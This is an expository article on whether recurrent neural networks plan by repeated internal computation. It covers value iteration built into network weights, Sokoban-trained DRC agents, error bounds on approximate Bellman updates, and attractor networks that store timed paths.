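# Planning by repeated internal computation in neural networks, and how gradient descent finds it

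## Planning before acting, and what an internal step is

A neural network might plan by repeated internal computation, updating its hidden activity several times without new input before choosing an action. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that improves a measured score. Because training optimizes only this score, it is an open question in each case whether the resulting updates to hidden activity amount to planning or to many useful learned responses.

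### States, rewards and values

Most research on the question uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent (here, a program built around the network) learns by acting and collecting reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Five squares form a column. The agent starts on one of the three middle squares and can move up or down. The episode ends when it reaches the top or bottom square, and only entering the bottom square gives a reward, which is 1.

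The *state* is the square the agent occupies, the *actions* are up and down, and the *reward* is the number the environment returns after each action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every state. The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each move of delay, so later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the discounted sum of future rewards that the agent can expect from there.

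Take γ = 0.9 and an agent that always moves well. The square just above the goal is worth 1, the next one up 0.9 and the one above that 0.81. From the central square, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up only 0.9 × 0.81, about 0.73, because the agent then has to come back. With γ = 0 only the very next reward counts, and from the central square both moves look equally worthless. With γ = 1 they tie again, this time because a detour costs nothing. For an environment without chance, the values under the best policy satisfy Bellman's equation,

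V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ V(s′) ],

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state to which that action leads. A state's value therefore depends only on the next reward and on the values next door. This locality is what makes it plausible that a network with short-range connections could work out values by repeating one small calculation.

### Planning at the moment of choice

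Decision-time planning means choosing the current action by evaluating the predicted consequences of possible future actions. In its simplest form, which Murphy calls forward search, the agent considers every action, every state that could follow, every action from there, and so on to a fixed depth, the *horizon*. It adds up the rewards along each path, adds an estimate of the value remaining after the horizon, takes the first action of the best path, and searches again from the resulting state. The computation required grows exponentially with the horizon. With four possible actions at each step and no randomness, looking ten steps ahead means considering about a million sequences.

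In background planning, the agent uses its predictions to generate imagined experience and improves its policy with that experience, either while it is not acting or in parallel with acting (*A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, 2022). Decision-time methods were developed around board games, where the exact rules are available and a player has time to compute, while background methods were developed for settings where the agent must respond fast. An agent trained by background planning may afterwards act without any planning, so we can't infer from its training what it computes before a move.

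Agents are also classified by what they contain. A *model-based* agent has an explicit transition model, which predicts how actions change the state, and uses it to search or train. A *model-free* agent learns a policy or values directly from reward, with no separately trained transition model and no programmed search. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, among the notable decision-time planners. MuZero is model-based, since it learns a transition model and uses it in a search that its designers wrote.

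In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) order planning agents by how much of the planning process people built in. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game and a search algorithm, while MuZero is given only the search algorithm. Thinker learns how to search, but it still has an explicit model to search in. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent agent, has neither an explicit model nor a built-in search algorithm. Bush and colleagues list it only as a potential planner before they examine it.

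### One update, applied many times

The network of interest here holds a hidden state h, an array of numbers, and changes it by the rule

h(n+1) = F(h(n), x), for n = 0, 1, …, N − 1,

where x encodes the current observation. The function F and its weights are the same at every repetition. After N repetitions a final part of the network turns h(N) into probabilities for the possible actions, and the agent takes one. A single application of F is an *internal step* (some papers say "tick"). An *environment step* is one action taken in the world together with the observation that follows it.

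*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the DRC with this structure. The network receives the encoded observation again at every internal step, and each environment step starts from the previous one's final hidden state. Because the hidden state carries over, internal steps add up across environment steps. An agent with N = 3 that must stand still for its first five environment steps gets fifteen internal steps before its first real move. Researchers use these enforced pauses, called *thinking steps*, to give a trained agent more computation without altering it.

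Internal steps reuse the same weights, whereas each layer of an ordinary deep network has its own and must learn a computation separately even if an earlier layer has already learned it. The DRC combines layers and internal steps by stacking D modules with different weights and running the whole stack N times. Running one module nine times needs no more weights than running it once, while stacking nine modules needs nine sets. Because repetition only adds more rounds of the same computation, it suits a procedure like Bellman's equation, where every round is alike, but is poorly suited to a task in which each stage needs a different computation.

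Language models that reason in writing also compute before they answer, but they do it by producing tokens. The model samples each token and feeds it back in as input, and a person can read it too. An internal step samples nothing and produces no text, and it passes the whole array of numbers to the next step. The two also differ in what determines when to stop. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) describes an abstract model of thinking, without forward prediction or search, in which the agent learns when to stop thinking because good timing raises its reward. In a network with fixed N, the designer chooses when to stop in advance.

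### What counts as planning without an explicit model

Many definitions of planning ask for deliberation with an explicit model, and Murphy, too, records a usage in which "planning", unlike "learning", requires one. Under such a definition a model-free network cannot plan, whatever goes on inside it. Bush and colleagues therefore set three conditions that do not refer to a model component. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and they require that the agent

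- forms plans,
- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- is influenced by them when it acts.

This definition is looser than the model-based one only in that the agent, which must still predict consequences, can do so by any means. It still excludes background planning. Bush and colleagues cite precedent in classical AI and neuroscience, where researchers describe planning as choosing among action sequences by their outcomes and do not require a separate predictor.

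A critic can question the word "somehow". An agent that always takes the left-hand corridor may well encode "left-hand corridor" in its hidden activity several moves ahead, and that activity may well steer it, even though the agent never weighed the right-hand one. It forms something like a plan and acts on it, so whether it counts as planning depends on whether it evaluates its plans, which is the hardest of the conditions to observe. An investigator can inspect what MuZero's model predicts for each action, but there is no agreed place to look in a network without such a model. Bush and colleagues support this condition mainly with examples in which a decoded plan meets a problem and changes.

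The reply is that whether a network has an explicit component is a matter of engineering, which is an odd thing to include in a word's definition. In the university slides *Planning and Learning*, Platt defines a model as anything the agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. Knowledge spread through a network's weights could meet that definition. So it seems right to say that a network has a transition model whenever something in it encodes how actions change the state. It also seems right to accept the looser definition of planning, provided that whoever applies it tests for evaluation rather than inferring it from the other two conditions.

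Guez and colleagues went further and left mechanism out of their account. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They looked for three behaviours one would expect of a planner: coping with new situations from a vast range of combinations, learning from relatively little data, and doing better with more time to think. These signs are useful and easy to measure. But other mechanisms might also produce them, so Bush and colleagues examined hidden activity.

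### Sokoban

Both groups test their agents mainly on Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s about a warehouse keeper. In the version that Bush and colleagues use, the agent moves up, down, left or right on an eight-by-eight grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent can push a box one square by walking into it, but can't pull boxes. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The agent loses 0.01 for every environment step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gains 10 when all four boxes are on targets. The episode ends at that point or after roughly 115 to 120 environment steps.

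The game is hard because the agent can't pull boxes. If a box is in a corner with walls above it and to its left, the agent would have to stand where the left wall is to push it right, or where the upper wall is to push it down. The box is stuck, and unless that corner is a target, the level is lost, though the episode can continue for another hundred steps. Other mistakes are harder to see. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns a reward of 1 immediately but may block the only path to a target behind it. Bush and colleagues train with a discount factor of γ = 0.97, which makes a final reward of 10 that is fifty moves away worth about 2.2 now, so the agent has some incentive, though not a large one, to look beyond the immediate reward.

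With boards of any size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. No known shortcut works for all levels. Guez and colleagues generated many levels and kept some for testing, so an agent cannot do well on the test levels by memorising solutions. The board is also fully visible and moves have predictable results, so any benefit from extra internal steps cannot come from recalling what the agent no longer sees. Still, Sokoban does not force an agent to plan. A rule such as "never push a box into an empty corner" prevents many irreversible mistakes without any lookahead, and a network can store a great many such rules.

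### How training shapes a repeated update

To train F, gradient descent has to know how each weight affected the result, and the same weights acted N times. Backpropagation through the steps works this out from the end. Let L be a loss, a number that training should make small, and suppose that it depends on h(N). The procedure finds how L changes with h(N), then uses the chain rule to find how it changes with h(N−1), and so on back to the start. Write J(k) for the matrix that describes how a small change in h(k−1) alters h(k), and θ for the weights. The gradient is then a sum with one term for each internal step:

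dL/dθ = Σ (n = 1 to N) ∂L/∂h(N) · J(N) J(N−1) ⋯ J(n+1) · ∂h(n)/∂θ,

where the last factor counts only the direct effect of the weights at step n, and the product of matrices drops out when n = N. A change that helps at late steps and hurts at early ones may cancel in this sum. The product is the delicate part. If every J halves a signal, ten steps leave about a thousandth of it, and if every J enlarges it by half, ten steps multiply it by nearly 58. The chain can also run on across environment steps, because the hidden state does. Bush and colleagues unroll twenty environment steps of three internal steps each, which makes sixty applications of the update in one chain.

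That still leaves the question of what to use as L, since reward comes from the environment and the agent has no formula for it to differentiate. A policy gradient gets round this by trial. The agent samples its actions from its own probabilities, observes the discounted reward g that follows, and moves the weights in the direction

(g − v) · ∇ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that it gave to the action it took, ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights, and v is its own prior estimate of the value. If the estimate was 2 and the agent collected 5, the action becomes more likely, with a strength of 3; if it collected 1, less likely. Murphy traces the basic method to an algorithm called REINFORCE, and explains that subtracting v makes the estimate less noisy. A method that learns v alongside the policy goes by the name *actor-critic*, and both the DRC's inventors and Bush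 and colleagues train in this way. The gradient of log π passes back through the internal steps just as the gradient of L does. The update contains no term for plans, no example of a correct route and no mark against a particular internal step, only one noisy number for each action taken.

### Three claims to keep apart

"A recurrent network can plan" can mean three things. The first is that there are weights for which F, repeated N times, carries out a planning procedure. One worked construction proves this for a given task and network size, and no training run can refute it. The second is that training reaches such weights. This depends on the tasks, the reward, the architecture and the random starting point, so testing it requires experiments, preferably with more than one run. The third is that a given trained network has such weights. A high score is weak evidence for this, because a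 *shortcut solution*, a learned rule that does well on the training tasks without planning and fails when those tasks change, can produce the same score.

If a trained network plans, then suitable weights exist and training has found them at least once. But constructing such weights by hand does not show that gradient descent will find them, and finding them in one training run does not show that the next run will. Existence is the easiest of the three to establish, because a person can write the weights down.

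## Building a lookahead planner by hand from repeated local updates

A person can write down the weights of a network that plans by copying an old method. Value iteration, which Richard Bellman published in the 1950s, starts from a guess V(0) at the value of every state, usually 0, and then improves all the guesses at once by the rule

V(k+1)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(k)(s′) ],

where k counts the updates. This is Bellman's equation, with r for the reward and the latest guesses on the right-hand side in place of the true values. Each use of the rule can serve as one internal step.

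### What k updates compute

If every guess starts at 0, V(k)(s) is the largest discounted reward that an agent can collect from s within k actions. The proof is by induction. With no actions left, the agent collects 0, which equals V(0)(s). Suppose the claim holds for k, and take any plan of k + 1 actions. Its first action a earns r(s, a) and leads to s′. The other k actions can earn at most V(k)(s′), discounted by γ because they come one step later. For each first action, some plan reaches this limit, so the maximum over first actions, V(k+1)(s), is also the maximum over whole plans. States in which the episode has ended keep the value 0.

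The lecture notes *Value Iteration* (Van Roy, 2025) give an undiscounted example in which a road map has seven junctions, reaching the destination earns 70, and each road subtracts its length from the total. From the starting junction, the best total within two actions is 59. A third action allows a route with more roads but a shorter total length (3 + 2 + 5 = 10), which raises the best total to 60.

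Forward search evaluates every sequence of actions separately. Value iteration evaluates each action in each state once per round, because sequences that reach the same state share whatever follows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts Bellman's example of the difference. Treating a ten-stage decision with ten settings per stage as one big problem takes 10¹⁰ evaluations, or 2.77 million hours at one per second, while working stage by stage turns it into ten small problems.

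The argument assumes that the states can be listed and that rewards stay the same while the agent carries out its plan. If rewards change during that time, the agent needs a timed path.

### Five rooms in a line

Rooms A, B, C, D and E stand in a line, and a side room opens off A. Entering E pays 1, entering the side room pays 0.5, and either ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the updates give these values:

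| Updates | A | B | C | D | At A: take side room | At A: move to B | Better choice at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | side room |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | side room |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.405 | side room |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.729 | B |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.729 | B |

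The reward in E reaches D at the first update, C at the second, B at the third and A at the fourth, losing a tenth of its value at each room after D. Until the fourth update, an agent at A has no reason to walk away from the side room. B's 0.45 in the second row comes from the side room, the only reward within two actions of B, and the third update replaces it with 0.81. The 0.405 in the third row comes from a plan to walk from A to B and back before taking the side room.

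More updates lead the planner to choose the distant goal only if γ is high enough. From A, the reward in E is worth γ³, which is less than the side room's 0.5 when γ is below about 0.79. The side room is then the right choice at every horizon, so the planner should still choose it after a hundred updates.

### The same update as message passing

Because the rule is local, it works as message passing along relations, in the direction opposite to movement. An action leads from room B to room C, so C sends its current value to B. B discounts each value it receives, adds the reward for that move and keeps the largest result. *Convergent Graph Solvers* (2021) describes value iteration for predictable environments in this way, with states as nodes, allowed moves as edges and rewards attached to the edges.

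Graph neural networks apply the same scheme to longer lists of numbers. Each node updates its list using the previous list and a combination of its neighbours' lists. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the maximum, the sum and a smooth maximum as possible ways to combine them. Value iteration is the special case in which each node holds a single number.

The states do not have to update at the same time. Van Roy imagines one processor per state, some faster than others, and proves that the values still converge as long as every state keeps updating. Choosing a good order can also save work. In the five rooms, updating D first, then C, B and A, gives the final values in one sweep. A network that updates all its units in parallel can't save work this way.

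### Writing the update in network parts

Put the values of the four rooms in which the agent still has a choice into a list, V = (V(A), V(B), V(C), V(D)), and call the actions left and right, where left from A enters the side room. The reward lists are r_left = (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and r_right = (0, 0, 0, 1). For each action, a *relation matrix* has a 1 in row s and column s′ if the action leads from s to s′, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying V by these matrices moves its numbers one place along:

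P_left V = (0, V(A), V(B), V(C))

P_right V = (V(B), V(C), V(D), 0)

One internal step is then

V ← max( r_left + 0.9 P_left V, r_right + 0.9 P_right V ),

taken room by room. The zeros stand for the two rooms that end the episode. Starting from zeros, the first step gives (0.5, 0, 0, 1) and the second (0.5, 0.45, 0.9, 1), as in the table.

In the earlier notation, V is the hidden state h, the reward lists are the input x, and the matrices 0.9 P_left and 0.9 P_right are weights. These matrices are also a transition model, although the network has no separate module for it. Each step needs the reward lists, which suits the DRC because it receives its observation again at each internal step.

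Each of the two matrices applies the same operation in every room, fetching the number from the room next door. A layer that applies the same small set of weights at every position is a convolution. On a grid, a convolution with one channel per action can fetch the values above, below, left and right of every square, as in *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016). *Reinforcement Learning via Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) also expresses a whole Bellman update as a single layer whose output becomes its next input.

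*Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that using the same weights everywhere makes every action have the same effect at every position. This is wrong near walls, where some moves are blocked. A designer can give each wall square a large negative reward, so that the maximum never selects a move into it, or can gate the value passed back from the next state s′. For example, let o be 1 if a door is open and 0 if it is closed. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the unit max(0, V(s′) + o − 1) outputs V(s′) when the door is open and 0 when it is closed. In Sokoban the walls differ from level to level, so this information has to come from the observation and cannot be stored in the weights.

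Rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can compute the maximum of two numbers exactly, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). With four actions, two rounds of pairwise comparison are enough to find the maximum.

Smooth units can only come close. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, define two common substitutes, in which a number β sets the sharpness:

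log-sum-exp = (1/β) log Σ exp(β xᵢ)

softmax-weighted average = Σ xᵢ exp(β xᵢ) / Σ exp(β xᵢ)

For two actions, the weighted average is a gate, g·a + (1 − g)·b, where g approaches 1 as a − b grows. That makes it the natural choice in networks like the DRC, which contain many gates. For values of 0.729 and 0.5 at β = 10, log-sum-exp gives 0.739 and the weighted average gives 0.708.

The readout uses a list with a 1 for the agent's room and 0 elsewhere to select that room's two options just before the last maximum, and the larger one determines the action. If the readout instead recalculates the options from the neighbours' final values, it adds another round of lookahead, so three internal steps are enough to send the agent from A towards E.

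The hidden state so far contains values but no explicit plan. After four updates, "right" has the highest value in all four rooms, and a designer can add a unit to each room that records the action with the highest value. Following these records from A gives the route to E. The network then fairly clearly meets the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, because it forms a sequence of actions, compares it with others by predicted reward and acts on the result.

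Transformers, the attention-based architecture behind most language models, can also carry out these updates. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out one step of value iteration. *One for All* (2026) gives explicit transformer weights for any chosen number of value updates, and *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) does the same with one layer applied repeatedly. These last two constructions estimate the value of a fixed policy. They take no maximum over actions, so they don't choose a better policy. The second paper also notes that other weights could carry out the same update, which is a good reason not to expect a trained planner's weights to match hand-written ones exactly.

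### How errors add up

A trained network would carry out the update only roughly, so it matters how much inaccuracy the method can bear.

If two lists of values differ by at most d in every state, then after one update the values of each option differ by at most γd, and so do the values of the best option. The update leaves the true values unchanged, so k updates shrink the largest error in a wrong initial guess to at most γᵏ times its starting size. In the five rooms, the largest error starts at 1 and falls to 0.9, 0.36, 0.229 and 0 over four updates. The bound allows 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656, so it is correct but far from tight.

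This matters when the hidden state carries over from one environment step to the next, because V(0) is then the network's earlier result. V(k) becomes the highest total, over all sequences of k actions, of the return plus the discounted old value of the final state. Planning needs fewer updates when the old values are accurate, but errors in them shrink slowly. At γ = 0.97, the discount in Bush and colleagues' Sokoban training, the guaranteed rate halves these errors in about 23 internal steps.

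Next, suppose every update is off by up to δ. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) lists rounding, storing the values approximately and sampling transitions as possible causes. Each update multiplies the old error by γ and adds up to δ of new error, so the total never exceeds δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ). In the five rooms, if the final comparison is exact, per-update errors below about 0.09 cannot close the gap between 0.729 and 0.5, so they cannot change the choice at A after four updates.

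A smooth maximum is an error of this kind. Log-sum-exp is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most log|A|/β, where |A| is the number of actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states this bound for β = 1 and proves that the softened update still shrinks errors by the discount factor. The excess therefore adds up to at most log|A|/(β(1 − γ)). With two actions, β = 10 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.069 per update and 0.69 in total. The error in the five rooms is much smaller, and A settles near 0.79 instead of 0.729. But in a closed loop of empty rooms with two actions in each, log-sum-exp adds 0.069 at every update, so the loop's value rises to 0.69 although it contains no reward. An agent one move away would enter the loop instead of taking a certain 0.5.

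The weighted average tends to be too low. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) proves that repeated updates with it never settle above the true optimum, and Pan and colleagues derive the same limits for its error, log|A|/β per update and log|A|/(β(1 − γ)) in total. The average's weakness is that it can enlarge differences. If the better of two options rises slightly and the other falls by the same amount, the average can move by up to 1.2 times that amount. Multiplying by γ = 0.9 gives 1.08, so an update may move two lists of values further apart, and the values may have more than one fixed point. Pan and colleagues fix this by increasing β with each update. An internal step with fixed weights could do the same only if the hidden state also kept some kind of count of the updates.

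### From wrong values to wrong actions

Errors in an agent's value estimates reduce its reward only when they change its actions. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee bound the loss for an agent that always takes the action that looks best. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value. The agent can then overestimate the state a worse action leads to by at most ε and underestimate the state the best action leads to by at most ε. Both states are one move ahead, so their values are discounted by γ, and a single choice loses at most 2γε. The agent can lose that much at every move, with each later loss discounted by another factor of γ, so the total loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

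Small errors can do this in the five-room example. Suppose the network overestimates the value of A by 0.09, giving 0.819, and underestimates the value of C by 0.09, giving 0.81. An agent in B then goes left to A. In A, B still looks better than the side room, so the agent goes back to B. It moves between the two rooms forever and earns nothing, although no value is off by more than 0.09. The loss from B is 0.81, which is within the bound of 1.62.

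| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting error that may remain after 15 updates | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Total from an error of 0.01 per update | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Total from log-sum-exp, four actions, β = 100 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 1.39 |
| Reward lost through a value error of 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 1.98 |

These are worst cases, and they compound. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 per update may become a value error of 0.1, which may reduce the policy's return by 1.8, more than the maximum return available in the five rooms. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012) shows that policies that change from one move to the next can remove one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from this compound loss.

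Checking ε directly requires the true values, but the course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* show how to bound it by applying the exact update once more and measuring the largest change in any value. If no value changes by more than 0.01 at γ = 0.9, all of them are within 0.1 of the true values. The notes also give a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) on the loss when the readout compares stored option values instead of computing them from the neighbours.

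Singh and Yee warn that an agent can fail completely and still have a small loss. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes fifty moves after the next move is worth about 0.005 now, so an agent that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure.

Wrong values often do little harm in practice, because only their order matters. Deac, Bacon and Tang (2020), in *Graph neural induction of value iteration*, trained a message-passing network on randomly connected environments with 20 states, giving it the correct value of every state after every update. On environments with 100 states, its values had a mean squared error of about 5, yet the actions it chose matched the best ones about 99% of the time. Agreement fell to between 88% and 89% when the states formed a line, like the five rooms, and to about 70% in a deterministic maze, even though the update is simplest to write by hand in such cases.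 Deac and colleagues expected this drop, since they had trained the network only on dense graphs with random transitions.

### Chance and wrong relations

When an action can have several outcomes, V(s′) gives way to an average over them, weighted by their probabilities:

V(k+1)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(k)(s′) ].

Deac and colleagues match this formula to message passing term by term. Each successor's message is its value multiplied by γ and by its probability. The node sums the messages for each action, adds the reward, and then takes the maximum over actions. If the rules are the same for every problem, the probabilities can replace the 1s in the relation matrices. If the probabilities are given as input instead, the network has to multiply one activity by another, which a gate can do but a plain linear layer cannot.

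Suppose that each move to the right in the five rooms has a one in five chance of failing and leaving the agent where it was. The choice at A then changes at the fifth update instead of the fourth. Moving right is worth 0.560 at the fifth update, and with more updates this value approaches 0.660 but never reaches it, because a move might fail any number of times. V(k) is now the best expected return from k actions when the agent can choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, and a fixed sequence of actions cannot always match that return.

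The network must average over the possible outcomes of each action before taking the maximum over actions. A network that instead took the maximum over all possible outcomes would value each action as if its best outcome were certain, and would still give A a value of 0.729. If half of all moves to the right failed, heading for E would be worth slightly less than 0.5 and the side room would be the better choice, but this network would still select the move to the right.

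Relations can also be wrong. If the network lacks the relation from C to D, the reward in E never reaches A, and the agent settles for 0.5 when it could have had 0.729. If the network instead has a false relation from A directly to D, A is worth 0.9 after two updates. The agent walks into the wall, stays in A, and repeats the mistake because it plans with the same relations. Taking the maximum favours options whose values are overestimated, so false relations do more harm than missing ones unless observation corrects them.

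Wrong probabilities do less damage. A network with a slip rate of one in ten, when the true rate is one in five, gives A a value of 0.697 instead of 0.660. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, relate the loss from such errors to the Wasserstein distance between the assumed and true transitions, which measures how much probability is misplaced and how far. Misplacing probability in a neighbouring room, as the wrong slip rate does, therefore counts for less than misplacing it in a distant one, as the invented door from A to D does.

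### When there are too many states to list

So far every state has had its own unit. In Sokoban, a state is an arrangement of the agent and the boxes. Four boxes on 64 squares can be arranged in 635,376 ways, and the agent can be on any of the other 60 squares, which makes about 38 million states for a single level without inner walls. Weights for such a network exist in principle, but building it would be impractical. The economics survey gives about 10⁴⁷ legal positions for chess and 10¹⁷¹ for Go.

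A *factored representation* avoids this problem by keeping numbers for parts of the state, such as the position of each box, and combining them when needed. A network for Sokoban almost has to use one, but values don't divide into the same parts as the state. For example, suppose either of two boxes could fill a single target, and the value is 1 if at least one box is in a good position and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up one number per box will count the target twice when both are well placed. Even the best choice of numbers is off by 0.25 in some state. If that error recurs at every update, the bound δ/(1 − γ) allows a total error of 2.5 at γ = 0.9, which is too loose to be useful because no true value exceeds 1.

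Convergence is also no longer certain, because the exact update shrinks errors but fitting its result back into the factored form can enlarge them again. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) bounds the loss for a related method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The bound multiplies the accumulated error by 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 180 at γ = 0.9, so it is useful only if the factored form fits the problem almost perfectly. Singh and Yee's theorem doesn't help here because it assumes the values are already good.

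Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, plan by working backward from the goal, without using values. They describe a state as a set of facts about objects, such as "A is on B". If the goal is to clear block B and block A sits on it, the agent must first clear A, then free its hand, then lift A. Each layer of their network turns the current subgoals into those that must hold one action earlier, so the depth grows with the length of the plan. The *breadth* is the largest number of objects that one hidden vector describes together. With ten objects, a network of breadth 2 needs about a hundred vectors, and one of breadth 5 needs about a hundred thousand.

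For stacking blocks, a constant breadth is enough however many blocks there are, because the agent has to protect only one finished subgoal while it works on the next. Mao and colleagues find no such constant for Sokoban, because boxes get in one another's way and the number of conditions to track grows with the level. Their theorems give network sizes that are sufficient for planning but don't show that those sizes are necessary, so they don't rule out a modest network that plans well on eight-by-eight levels. They do mean that nobody knows how to construct such a network by hand.

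Repeated local updates can still solve parts of the game exactly. Walking to a given square while all the boxes stay still has at most 64 states, one per square. Pushing one box while the others stay still has at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 states, or 63 numbers for each square of the grid, which a convolutional network could hold. Neither problem includes deciding which box to push first or which target to leave open for it.

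## Planning when rewards change over time: storing a timed path in the hidden state

When rewards move while the agent is travelling, one value per place is not enough, so the network's hidden state has to distinguish times as well as places.

### Why one value per place fails

This example again uses five rooms in a line, A to E, but without the side room or any room that ends the episode. The agent starts in C, and at each action it can stay or move one room. A goal worth 1 is in A after exactly two actions and in C after exactly four. Only the route C, B, A, B, C collects both rewards, and it passes through B twice. The agent must go from B to A after one action, and from B to C after three. If each room has one fixed value, an agent that moves to the neighbouring room with the highest value can't do both, however many updates are used to compute the values, because A's value can't be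 both higher and lower than C's.

The obvious remedy is to give each room a separate value at each time. Each entry below is the reward for being in that room at that time plus the highest reachable entry in the next row, without discounting.

| Actions taken | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
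| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After one action, an agent in B compares 2 for A with 1 for C, and after three actions it compares 0 with 1. This is value iteration that uses a different reward in each round and keeps every round's result instead of overwriting it. The result is exact, but the table doesn't contain a route, so the agent has to work one out from the table one move at a time.

### Units for a place at a delay

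*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network, called a *spacetime attractor*, that stores the route itself. An attractor network's activity settles into one of a limited set of stable patterns, or fixed points. Each stable pattern in the spacetime attractor stands for a whole path, just as each one in a standard model of an animal's sense of direction stands for one heading. The idea comes from recordings in mice and monkeys, in which separate groups of prefrontal neurons simultaneously represented successive steps of a memorised sequence.

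Each unit stands for one place i at one delay δ, and its activity q(δ, i) expresses the plan to be at i in δ actions' time. With 16 places and a horizon of six actions, the network needs about a hundred units. The links between successive delays copy the environment's adjacency matrix A, where A(i, j) is 1 if one action leads from j to i and 0 otherwise. Each internal step has three parts:

τ Δz(δ, i) = −z(δ, i) + βR(δ, i) + log Σⱼ A(i, j) q(δ−1, j) + log Σₖ A(k, i) q(δ+1, k)

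z(δ, i) ← z(δ, i) − log Σⱼ exp z(δ, j)

q(δ, i) = exp z(δ, i)

R(δ, i) is the reward for being at place i after δ actions, and β, normally 9, sets the weight given to reward. An artificial reward of 20 at delay 0 marks the agent's current place. The first sum measures how well the plan for one action earlier supports place i, and the second measures the support from the plan for one action later. Because the rule adds logarithms, it multiplies the two kinds of support, so a place the agent can't reach from the previous step gets almost no activity, however large its reward.

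The second line makes the activities at each delay add up to 1, so a unit can become more active only if others at the same delay become less active. This represents the constraint that an agent can't be in two places at once. Jensen and colleagues suggest that one inhibitory neuron per delay could do this normalization in a brain.

### How the network settles on a path

When z stops changing, the activities satisfy

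q(δ, i) ∝ exp(βR(δ, i)) × Σⱼ A(i, j) q(δ−1, j) × Σₖ A(k, i) q(δ+1, k).

In the five rooms, a reward of 1 multiplies a room's weight by e⁹, or about 8,100. Suppose all units start equally active and, to keep the example short, each jumps straight to the value the rule gives it. After one round, almost all the activity at delay 0 is in C, at delay 2 in A and at delay 4 in C, because the inputs favor those rooms. Activity at delays 1 and 3 is still spread out. In the second round, the units at delay 1 receive support from C at delay 0 and A at delay 2. B is the only room within one action of both, so it takes almost all the activity at delay 1, and the same happens at delay 3. The network now holds the path C, B, A, B, C.

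The real network changes more slowly. With τ = 50, each internal step covers a fiftieth of the distance, and Jensen and colleagues ran 400 of these steps before every move.

The rule approximates a probability calculation. Suppose an agent wanders at random and, at each place it visits, passes a test with a probability that increases with the reward there. The calculation gives the probability that the agent was at each place at each time, given that it passed every test. The *forward-backward algorithm* computes this exactly, but it needs three groups of units for each delay, for messages from the past, messages from the future and their product. Jensen and colleagues use one group per delay and treat the delays as independent, then choose each delay's activities to fit its neighbours as closely as possible. In this derivation, the weights are the square roots of the random walk's transition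 probabilities. They replaced these with the adjacency matrix, partly because the exact answer gives more weight to places with few exits. They warn that the approximation may be quite poor. When they instead optimised the weights to match the exact probabilities, the weights between successive delays still resembled the adjacency matrix, with weaker links between delays further apart.

Treating the delays as independent is useful because it makes the network settle on one path instead of blending several. In a maze with separate routes to the goal, a thousand noisy runs ended on one route or the other without a strong bias. The network also usually settles on a shorter path over a longer one. But when Jensen and colleagues started it near a representation of the longer path, it stayed there, so a stable pattern is not necessarily the best plan.

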